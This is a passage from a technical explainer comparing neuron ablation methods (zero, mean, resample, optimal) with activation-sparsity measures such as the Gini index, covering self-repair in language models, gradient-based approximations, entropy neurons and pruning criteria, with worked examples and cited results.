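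Optimal ablation never has a larger effect than zero, mean or resample ablation on the same inputs. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the best constant gives a loss no higher than either. Resampling picks its replacement without regard to the current input, so its loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Since all four methods delete everything the activation conveyed about the input, Li and Janson attribute any effect beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

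They measured this excess in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11% of the zero-ablation effect, 18% of the resampling effect and 33% of the mean-ablation effect. By their argument, almost nine tenths of that component's zero-ablation effect was spoofing. The components were attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and whole feedforward blocks, each of which outputs hundreds of numbers. Ablating a neuron replaces only one number, so the gap may be smaller for neurons.

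The choice of ablation method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its value on the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

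Optimal ablation also has problems. If a component always conveys something definite about the input, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with. The best constant might also activate a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Another way to reduce spoofing is to train the network with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training, so the rest of the network learns to handle zeros. But this produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread the same work over many neurons.

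Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for individual neurons instead of whole components. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10%, with three random selections, in three language models and an image classifier. They also tried "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common activation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with half the neurons ablated.

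| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation give similar results, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between random selections. This is partly because the tested neurons sit inside attention heads and have no nonlinearity of their own. Most have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean and peak are both near zero. A ReLU neuron's mean can be much further from its peak.

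Resampling looks far worse, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. (The table shows the best of the three text sources for each language model.) Activations from real text or photographs would probably do less harm. The experiment removed thousands of neurons at once, so we can't tell from it how the choice of replacement would change a ranking of single neurons.

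### The choice of metric

With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, replacing their activations with those from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any replacement, 11.3 compared with 13.0 for zero ablation. But zero ablation gave higher accuracy, 11.2% compared with 7.6%. Accuracy depends only on whether the top answer is right, while loss also depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. If an ablation lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on every input, accuracy stays at 100% but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

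Ablating a neuron can also have a large effect on a single class while barely changing overall accuracy. In a classifier with a thousand equally common classes, if ablating a neuron cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 40% and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points.

Accuracy on one class can also mislead, because an ablated network may favour one answer. In the cats and dogs example, setting neuron 4 to 0 makes the network always answer "dog", so accuracy on cats falls to 0% and accuracy on dogs stays at 100%. Setting it to its mean of 2 makes every sum 4, so the network always answers "cat" and the two accuracies swap. Someone who looked only at cats would conclude from the first experiment that neuron 4 was essential and from the second that it was irrelevant.

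Some researchers compare the ablated network's output with the intact network's output instead of with the correct answers. Li and Janson do this using a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The divergence is zero for the intact network, so ablation can only raise it or leave it at zero. A neuron that usually improves the network's answers can therefore have the same score as one that usually makes them worse.

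When the metric uses the correct answers, the effect can be negative, meaning the network does better without the neuron. The neuron may push towards wrong answers on the inputs tested while helping on others, or the replacement value may happen to suit the task. Averaging can also hide large effects of opposite sign. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, but the average absolute effect is 1.

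Removing any large group of neurons usually does some harm. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also ablate a random group of the same size and composition. They count only the loss of accuracy beyond that of the random group as evidence that the chosen group matters for the task.

### Redundant neurons

Ablating neurons one at a time can miss them altogether when they do the same job. Suppose a network computes

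y = min(1, a₁ + a₂)

and both neurons have an activation of 1 on the same 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The output is then 1 on that 10% and 0 elsewhere. Setting a₁ to 0 changes nothing, because a₂ alone is enough to bring the output to 1, and the same goes for a₂. Setting both to 0 removes the output completely. The squared change is 1 on a tenth of the inputs, so the average is 0.1.

Other replacement values give different figures for the same pair:

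| Replacement | One neuron ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Activations on another input | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0.09 |

Resampling gives a single neuron an importance of 0.09, almost as high as the pair's under zero ablation, but this score is misleading. On inputs where both neurons should be inactive, resampling has a one in ten chance of copying in an activation of 1, which switches the output on. All of the 0.09 comes from this spoofing, since setting the neuron to 0 does not hurt the network's performance.

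Finding redundancy requires ablating neurons together. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. One compromise is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing a neuron over every order in which the neurons could be removed one at a time. In the example, removing either neuron has no effect if it goes first and an effect of 0.1 if it goes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.05. A real layer has too many groups to compute the value exactly, so researchers estimate it from a sample of them.

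### Self-repair in language models

In the last example, the second neuron doesn't change when the first is ablated, because its activation was already sufficient. In language models, later parts often do change when an earlier part is ablated, and this makes up for some of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Each attention head and feedforward layer in a language model adds its result to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own result adds to a given logit. If the other components' results stayed the same, ablating the component would lower the logit by that amount.

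McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the logit usually falls by less than the ablated layer contributed to it. They ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers increased their contribution, and late feedforward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such behaviour.

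Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. Self-repair appeared in every model family they tested, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

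Some of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total of its components' outputs by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, which scales up the remaining outputs. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. For one head they examined closely, the remaining outputs were scaled up on every token under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resampling. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

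Individual neurons can also make ablation understate a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons of this kind. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last feedforward layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. However, the neurons involved differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

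In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most self-repair works this way, with no reserve that switches on after the damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that were central to the answer. They then moved those neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A reserve mechanism should stay inactive at first and then switch on, whereas a neuron that always opposes the signal should oppose it less in proportion to the change.

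Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions in the network, and found that the contributions of 68 reliably rose or fell, roughly linearly, as the central neurons' signal weakened. Fifty-two of them opposed the central neurons and 16 supported them. Zero, mean and resample ablation each change the signal by an uncontrolled amount, which may explain part of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and chose the 81 because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The scaling factor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

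The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence in six Pythia models, and compared the models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not restored. One reason is that the smallest model has heads that normally lower the answer's logit by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it can recover more when that suppression weakens. Ablating heads with the same direct contribution can therefore have almost no effect in one model and a large effect in another.

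A researcher can look for repair by ablating one component and preventing another from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair that an attention head supplies as the further fall in performance when the head is frozen during an ablation. A score based on how much each head's contribution grew after the ablation correlated positively with this fall in 11 of 12 tests. The freezing test would detect no repair in the min(1, a₁ + a₂) example, because ablating a₁ does not change a₂'s activation. A researcher would have to ablate both neurons to see that they are redundant.

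How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stay near the top even if repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misranked, as are those whose loss the network repairs completely. The right score for the latter isn't obvious, because the network can do without them but they still produce part of the answer in normal operation.

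### Gradient approximations

Ablating every neuron separately requires one run of the network per neuron for every input. Li and Subramani studied models with between 229,376 and 350,208 feedforward neurons and used 1,000 prompts per task, so an exhaustive search would take over 200 million runs for each task and model. Gradients are much cheaper. A single backward pass through the network gives ∂F/∂a, the rate at which the output F changes with an activation a, for all the neurons at once. Treating the rate as constant all the way down to zero gives an estimate of the zero-ablation effect, known as gradient times activation:

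F(a) − F(0) ≈ a × ∂F/∂a

Attribution patching extends this to other replacement values by using (a − v) instead of a. The replacement value v is usually the neuron's activation on a similar input with a different answer.

Gradient times activation fails as an estimate of ablation's effect when the gradient isn't constant. If F = min(1, a) and a = 2, a small change in a has no effect, so the estimate is 0, although setting a to 0 would lower the output by 1. If F = max(0, a − 1) and a = 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, but ablation lowers the output by only 0.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe both problems, although their printed examples contain slips. The first has a maximum in place of the minimum, and the second has an activation just below the threshold instead of just above it.

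Conductance, their alternative, follows the input along a straight path from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. At each small step, it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point, and then adds up the results:

conductance = ∫ (∂F/∂a) da

In the first example, the gradient is 1 until a reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the conductance is 1. In the second example, the conductance is 0.1, and both values agree with ablation. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on the baseline.

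Conductance differs from ablation for redundant neurons. Suppose the output is min(1, a₁ + a₂), and an input activates both neurons so that their activations rise together from 0 to 1. The output stops rising when each activation reaches 0.5, so each neuron has a conductance of 0.5. Ablating either one alone has no effect, and gradient times activation is also 0 for both. Conductance divides the credit between them, which may be more useful for explaining a prediction but is less useful for deciding which single neuron can be removed.

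Conductance takes more computation than a single gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation didn't scale well, and they limited their ablation test to 100 images. In that test, conductance agreed with ablation far better than raw activations did. Gradient times activation agreed even more closely, but they discounted this result because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

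Newer versions of attribution patching reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Li and Subramani compared one of these with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. On the same examples, the two methods' scores for attention heads and feedforward blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the neurons that either method selected as most important for a task, both methods selected 16%. At least one of the methods must therefore estimate the ablation effect poorly for many neurons. A researcher can check the highest-scoring neurons by ablating them, but this will miss any important neurons that the gradient method scored near zero.

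## When and why do the two measures rank neurons differently?

We can work out both measures exactly for a simple neuron. Its activation is h on a fraction p of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and it reaches the network's output through a single weight w, with no nonlinearity in between. We measure the effect of ablating it by the average squared change in the output.

The Gini index of such a neuron is G = 1 − p. Zero ablation changes the output by wh on the active inputs and by nothing on the silent ones, so its effect is w²h²p. Mean ablation sets the activation to ph on every input. This changes the output by wh(1 − p) on the active inputs and by whp on the silent ones. Squaring and averaging gives w²h²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²], which simplifies to w²h²p(1 − p). With 1 − G in place of p, the two effects are:

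zero-ablation effect = w²h² (1 − G)

mean-ablation effect = w²h² G (1 − G)

Zero ablation ranks neurons with the same w and h in the reverse order of their Gini index. Mean ablation ranks them in the same order as the Gini index up to G = 0.5 and in reverse order above that. If one neuron is below 0.5 and another is above, mean ablation has a larger effect on the one closer to 0.5. For example, when w and h are both 1, the effect of mean ablation is 0.21 for a neuron with a Gini index of 0.3 and 0.09 for one with an index of 0.9.

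Here are four neurons that all have h = 1:

| Neuron | p | w | Gini | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.1 | 5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The Gini index ranks neurons C and D joint first, then B, then A. Zero ablation ranks them D, A, B, C, which moves C from joint first to last. Mean ablation ranks them D, B, C, A.

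The two measures can conflict even more sharply for a more realistic neuron, which doesn't just switch between two values. Suppose several ReLU neurons all have an outgoing weight of 1 and receive sums that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They differ only in the mean of that distribution, which each neuron's bias controls.

| Average incoming sum | Gini | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
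|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.92 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.91 | 0.075 | 0.068 |

A lower bias makes the neuron active less often and more weakly, so its Gini index rises and both of its ablation effects fall. In this case, even mean ablation gives the opposite ranking to the Gini index over the whole range of biases.

### Outgoing weights

Neurons C and D have identical activations, so no statistic computed from activations alone can separate them. Ablating D changes the output 25 times as much, because D's outgoing weight is five times as large and the effect scales with the square of that weight. Multiplying the Gini index by the weight wouldn't fix the ranking, because C would still score 0.9 and B 0.5, while both kinds of ablation rank B above C.

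The ablation effect depends on the height h in the same way as on w, and the Gini index ignores both. There is a good reason to ignore h when w is left out. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. The neuron's activations double and their variance quadruples, but the Gini index and the ablation effects stay the same. Only the product wh affects the output, so a score that includes h but not w can change even when the network's function does not.

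In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) delete the neurons whose activations have the lowest variance and replace each activation with its mean. They call variance the optimal criterion because it equals the expected squared error that this replacement causes in a neuron's activation. The weakness in this argument is that variance is optimal for reconstructing the activations, but it is optimal for reconstructing the layer's output only if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and vary independently. Neurons C and D both have a variance of 0.09, but deleting D does far more damage.

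An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) include the weights in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*. Their score for an input channel of a layer is

score = variance of the activation × sum of its squared outgoing weights

This criterion is the mean-ablation effect from the simple example, extended to a neuron that feeds many others. It was presented as a substitute that takes less computation than replacing each channel with its mean and measuring the error in the layer's output. Because the layer is linear, the two agree exactly for a single channel, apart from a constant factor. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) uses the same criterion. *RCPU* (2025) describes an older score, Wanda-sp, which multiplies the length of a neuron's outgoing weight vector by the length of its activation vector. The square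 of this score, divided by the number of inputs, is the zero-ablation effect. People who delete neurons from language models thus already rank them by formulas for ablation, which contain the two quantities that the Gini index lacks.

The formulas apply to one neuron at a time, and the effect of ablating several neurons together is not generally the sum of their individual effects. Suppose neuron B has an exact copy with the same outgoing weight. Mean ablation of either one has an effect of 0.25, but ablating both doubles the change in the output and gives an effect of 1. If the copy's outgoing weight were −1 instead, the two contributions would cancel and ablating both would have no effect.

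### Rarely active neurons

Neurons A, B and C have the same weight and height, so each adds exactly 1 to the output whenever it is active. Their zero-ablation effects differ only because the effect is averaged over all inputs, including those on which the neuron is inactive. Being inactive on most inputs raises a neuron's Gini index but lowers its average ablation effect.

A change to the dataset can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions. If, for every existing input, we add nine that don't activate neuron C, the neuron is active on 1% of inputs instead of 10%. Its Gini index rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and its zero-ablation effect falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although removing it does as much damage as before on the inputs that activate it.

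We can remove the penalty for rare activation by averaging only over the inputs on which the neuron is active. The effects then become w²h² for zero ablation and w²h²G² for mean ablation.

| Neuron | Gini | Zero ablation, active inputs only | Mean ablation, active inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.9 | 25 | 20.25 |

Zero ablation now gives A, B and C the same score, regardless of how rarely each is active. Mean ablation ranks them in the same order as the Gini index because it replaces each activation with the neuron's mean. If a neuron is active on most inputs, its mean is close to its active value, so the replacement changes little. If a neuron is rarely active, its mean is close to zero, so the replacement removes nearly the whole activation.

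The effect of ordinary mean ablation also includes changes on silent inputs, where it switches the neuron partly on. For an on-off neuron, these changes make up a fraction p of the total effect. They therefore account for half of neuron B's effect of 0.25 and a tenth of neuron C's.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in some of the experiments in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by "clipping" activations. They set a neuron to its mean only when its activation is above the mean, which leaves silent inputs unchanged. Rarely active neurons are still penalized unless the average also excludes the silent inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the effect of clipping an on-off neuron is w²h²G²(1 − G), which rises until G = 2/3 and then falls. Neuron B scores 0.125 and neuron C 0.081, so C still ranks below B.

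The right average depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the goal is a smaller network that works well on typical inputs, the average should reflect how often each neuron is needed. Averaging only over the inputs on which a neuron is active is better for finding neurons that handle rare but serious cases, because removing such a neuron barely changes overall accuracy, as in the earlier example of a classifier with a thousand classes.

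However, scores based only on active inputs are harder to compare, because each neuron is tested on a different set. A neuron that is active on one input in 10,000 has only ten active inputs in a sample of 100,000, so its score may be unreliable. For a nonlinearity such as GELU, which rarely gives exactly zero, the researcher must also choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

### Constant activations

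Neuron A has the same activation on every input. Its Gini index and mean-ablation effect are both 0, but its zero-ablation effect is 1. The neuron acts as a bias, so we could delete it and add its constant contribution wh to the next layer's bias without changing the network's output.

Berisha and colleagues do this for every neuron they delete. If μⱼ is the mean of neuron j and wⱼ is its vector of outgoing weights, the new bias is

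b′ = b + Σⱼ μⱼ wⱼ

where the sum runs over the deleted neurons. In DeiT-Base, an image classifier, they deleted a fifth of the neurons in the feedforward layers in this way, and accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.9% before any further training.

Restoring the mean may matter as much as choosing the right neurons. An and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It was 12.6 for the intact model. At a pruning ratio of 50%, it was 31.8 with their method and 366.4 with Wanda-sp. Their method also adds the lost means back as biases and adapts how much it removes from each layer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the ranking.

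*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes very large activations that behave almost like constants. They are entries in the running total passed from layer to layer, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here, but they can also be replaced with zero or their mean. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 texts, while the median entry had a magnitude of about 0.2. Setting just four such values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

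With so little variation, the Gini index of that largest activation would be only about 0.03 across the 100 texts. But that figure counts only the positions where the activation occurs, which in LLaMA2-7B are the first token and the first full stop or line break. Across all tokens, the index of the same entry would probably be close to 1, because the entry is enormous at one or two positions and usually small elsewhere. Whether an activation counts as constant or rare therefore depends on which tokens are included. The entry's mean across all tokens would also be tiny compared with 2,557, so replacing the activation with that mean would probably do about as much damage as zero ablation.

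Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, using separate means for first tokens and later ones. Setting the massive activations to their means was almost always harmless. Setting them to zero badly damaged some models but had little effect on others. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 10.9 to 109.7 in Falcon-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage.

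Adding a positive constant to a neuron's activation can also lower its Gini index, even though the activation varies as much as before. If we add a baseline of 1 to neuron C, its activation is 2 on a tenth of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Its Gini index falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.1/1.1 = 0.082, by the Rising Tide formula. Its mean-ablation effect is still 0.09, because its variance hasn't changed. Its zero-ablation effect rises from 0.1 to 1.3, because zero ablation now also removes the baseline.

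If we also subtract 1 from the next layer's bias, the network computes the same function as before. The Gini index therefore gives scores of 0.9 and 0.082 to neurons that have the same role in equivalent networks. Zero ablation also gives them different scores, and only mean ablation scores them equally.

### Nonlinear readouts

In a real network, a neuron's output usually passes through more nonlinear layers, but some of the conclusions above hold whatever those layers do. Mean ablation of a constant neuron still has no effect. Adding a baseline to a neuron's output and subtracting its contribution from the next layer's bias doesn't change the mean-ablation effect either.

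The penalty for rarity also survives for zero ablation. Nothing changes on inputs where the neuron is silent, so for any metric that averages over inputs,

zero-ablation effect = p × average effect on the active inputs

In a language model, attention carries information from one token to later ones, so ablating a neuron at one position can change predictions at later positions. The formula then holds only if each input is a whole text and p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active on at least one token.

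The squares of w and h drop out. Suppose the output is min(1, wa), so it can't rise above 1. Neurons C and D then both produce an output of 1 when active, and both have a zero-ablation effect of 0.1, even though D has a larger weight.

The turning point for mean ablation isn't always at G = 0.5 either. Suppose w = h = 1 and the next neuron outputs max(0, a − 0.8), which is zero for any activation up to 0.8. An on-off neuron's mean activation is p, so if it is active on at most 80% of inputs, replacing its activation with the mean has the same effect as replacing it with zero, 0.04p. The effect of mean ablation therefore peaks at G = 0.2, and above that point mean ablation ranks neurons in the reverse order of the Gini index.

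Even the last step of a language model can be far from linear. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two estimates of how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small directly adds to the correct token's logit. For one, they removed the head's output and let the final normalization adjust. For the other, they held the normalization fixed, which makes the step linear. The estimates differed by about 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model without the nonlinear part of the normalization, the difference was zero.

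### Entropy neurons

Some neurons act almost entirely through that final normalization. In GPT-2 this step, called LayerNorm, divides the running total by the standard deviation of its entries. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found such a neuron while studying copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. They expected neurons with large weights to be important, because training penalises large weights and should shrink those of a useless neuron. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were uninteresting and simply responded to the token that marks the start of a text. But the neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in one medium-sized model was in the final layer and affected the logits more uniformly than any other neuron in the model. Adding the same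 amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so this neuron seemed to do almost nothing.

But when they fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the standard deviation in LayerNorm rose sharply. Dividing by a larger number brings the logits closer together, which usually raises the entropy of the output (the model spreads its probability more evenly). They called it an entropy neuron.

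For example, suppose the part of the running total that determines the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that has no direct effect on the logits. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so normalization shrinks the useful part to 3/5 of its previous size. A gap of 5 between the top two logits becomes 3. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the leading one falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.049 if that token is right, but falls from 5.01 to 3.05 if it is wrong.

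Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism with mean ablation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the average absolute change in loss from ablating each neuron, first normally and then with the LayerNorm scaling held fixed. Fixing the scaling made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases a small fraction of the original. The entropy neurons' outgoing weights pointed almost entirely along about a dozen of the 768 directions in the running total, to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

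For an entropy neuron, the formula w²σ² predicts a large effect if w is the neuron's outgoing weight into the running total, but almost none if w is its effect on the logits with the scaling held fixed. Neither prediction captures what the neuron does. Its activations don't show this either, so its Gini index would be the same whether the next operation was LayerNorm or a fixed division.

Baroni and colleagues came close to making that comparison. They replaced the changing standard deviation in GPT-2 Medium's normalization with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model further to recover from each change. The same three neurons met the definition of entropy neurons before and after. Mean-ablating each one raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one. The extra training complicates this result because it may have altered the neurons' activations,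 and it weakened their effects even in a control model that kept its normalization. But the effects disappeared completely only in the model without the nonlinear scaling.

The choice of metric matters a great deal for entropy neurons. They mostly leave the ranking of tokens unchanged, so a test that checks only the top answer would tend to miss them. Average loss can miss them too, because they lower the loss when the model is confidently wrong and raise it slightly when the model is right. Stolfo and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in loss. In repetitive text, where GPT-2 Small becomes very confident, clipping one entropy neuron reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

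Entropy neurons sometimes influence which answer a model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases in which a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons switched the model between relying on the prompt and relying on its training more often than ablating random sets of neurons did.

### When the rankings should agree

The four-neuron example compared neurons with equal heights. If neurons have equal average activations instead, a rarely active neuron must have a higher peak, and the conclusion is reversed. With mean μ, an on-off neuron has h = μ/(1 − G), so the effects become:

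zero-ablation effect = w²μ² / (1 − G)

mean-ablation effect = w²μ² G / (1 − G)

Both ablation effects now rise with the Gini index at every value. The table of cats and dogs is an example, because all four of its neurons have a mean of 2. If each had an outgoing weight of 1 and a linear readout, the zero-ablation effects of neurons 1 to 4 would be 4, 8.25, 32 and 5, and the mean-ablation effects would be 0, 4.25, 28 and 1. Both rank the neurons in the order 3, 2, 4, 1, as the Gini index does.

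For neurons that aren't simply on or off, equal means and weights guarantee agreement only when the Lorenz curves don't cross. Neuron 5, with seven activations of 1 and one of 9, also has a mean of 2. Its ablation effects are 11 and 7, larger than neuron 2's, although its Gini index is lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.55. The Treves–Rolls score ranks this pair in the same order as ablation. When means and weights are equal, it always matches both ablation rankings, because it depends only on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. The Gini index is the worse of the two for predicting ablation effects from sparsity.

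The two rankings therefore agree in a trained network only if the rarely active neurons have high enough peaks or large enough outgoing weights to offset their inactivity. To have the same zero-ablation effect as neuron B, which is active on half the inputs, a neuron active on a tenth of them needs a wh √5 (about 2.2) times as large. For mean ablation, the factor is 1.7. The ratio must exceed these values for ablation to rank the rarer neuron above B, as the Gini index does.

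The evidence on this is mixed. In Pehlevan and Sompolinsky's simulated network, the more selective neurons had weaker peak responses, which would make the two rankings differ more. Gurnee and colleagues found the opposite tendency in "universal neurons", the 1% to 5% of neurons in the models they studied that had close counterparts in models trained from other random starting points. These neurons were active less often than others in the same layer and usually had larger weights.

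Large weights make the two measures more likely to agree on universal neurons but don't guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues added the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights, while the ablation effect depends on the product of the outgoing weight and the activation. They also inferred importance from the weight penalty in training and did not ablate each universal neuron to check. Many of these neurons had near duplicates in the same model, so ablating only one could have a small effect.

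All of these conditions assume that activations are never negative, but they can be in SwiGLU layers, where each activation is the product of two numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of both numbers. In one OLMo-7B neuron, the first number was positive and the second negative in 67.7% of cases, and the strongest of these activations usually came before adverbs such as "instead" or "later". Both numbers were negative in 17.3% of cases, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word.

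Mean ablation still applies to such a neuron, and with a linear readout its effect is still w²σ². But the Gini index of the absolute values does not correspond to that effect. The neuron described earlier, with an activation of −2 on every cat and +2 on every dog, has the same Gini index as a constant neuron, but its mean-ablation effect is 4w², while the constant neuron's is 0.

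## What have experiments found when activation statistics are set against ablation?

With no direct test of the per-neuron Gini against ablation to go on, the evidence has to come from related statistics. The one with the longest record is class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

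Here m is the neuron's average activation on its preferred class, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. The score is 0 if the neuron has the same average on every class and 1 if only one class activates it. For the cats and dogs, it puts the four neurons in the same order as the Gini index does:

| Neuron | Gini | Class selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
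| 3 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2, rearranged | 0.55 | 0 |

The last row has neuron 2's activations in a different order, with 5 and 3 on two cats, 4 and 4 on two dogs, and zero elsewhere. A neuron can therefore have a high Gini index and no class selectivity.

Whether a selective neuron must have a high Gini index depends on the number of classes. Replacing every activation with the average for its class moves activation from higher inputs to lower ones, so by the Robin Hood criterion it can't raise the index. Averaging over all the non-preferred classes can't raise it either, and leaves only the two values m and r. With C equally common classes, this gives a lower limit:

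G ≥ m / (m + (C − 1) r) − 1/C

When selectivity is 0.9, m is 19 times r. With ten classes, the neuron's Gini index must then be at least 0.58, but with 1,000 classes it could be as low as 0.02. Experiments on ten-class datasets are therefore better evidence about the Gini index than experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Class selectivity and overall performance

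Morcos and colleagues tested three kinds of image classifier: a fully connected network for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the test loss. They then compared this effect with the neuron's selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

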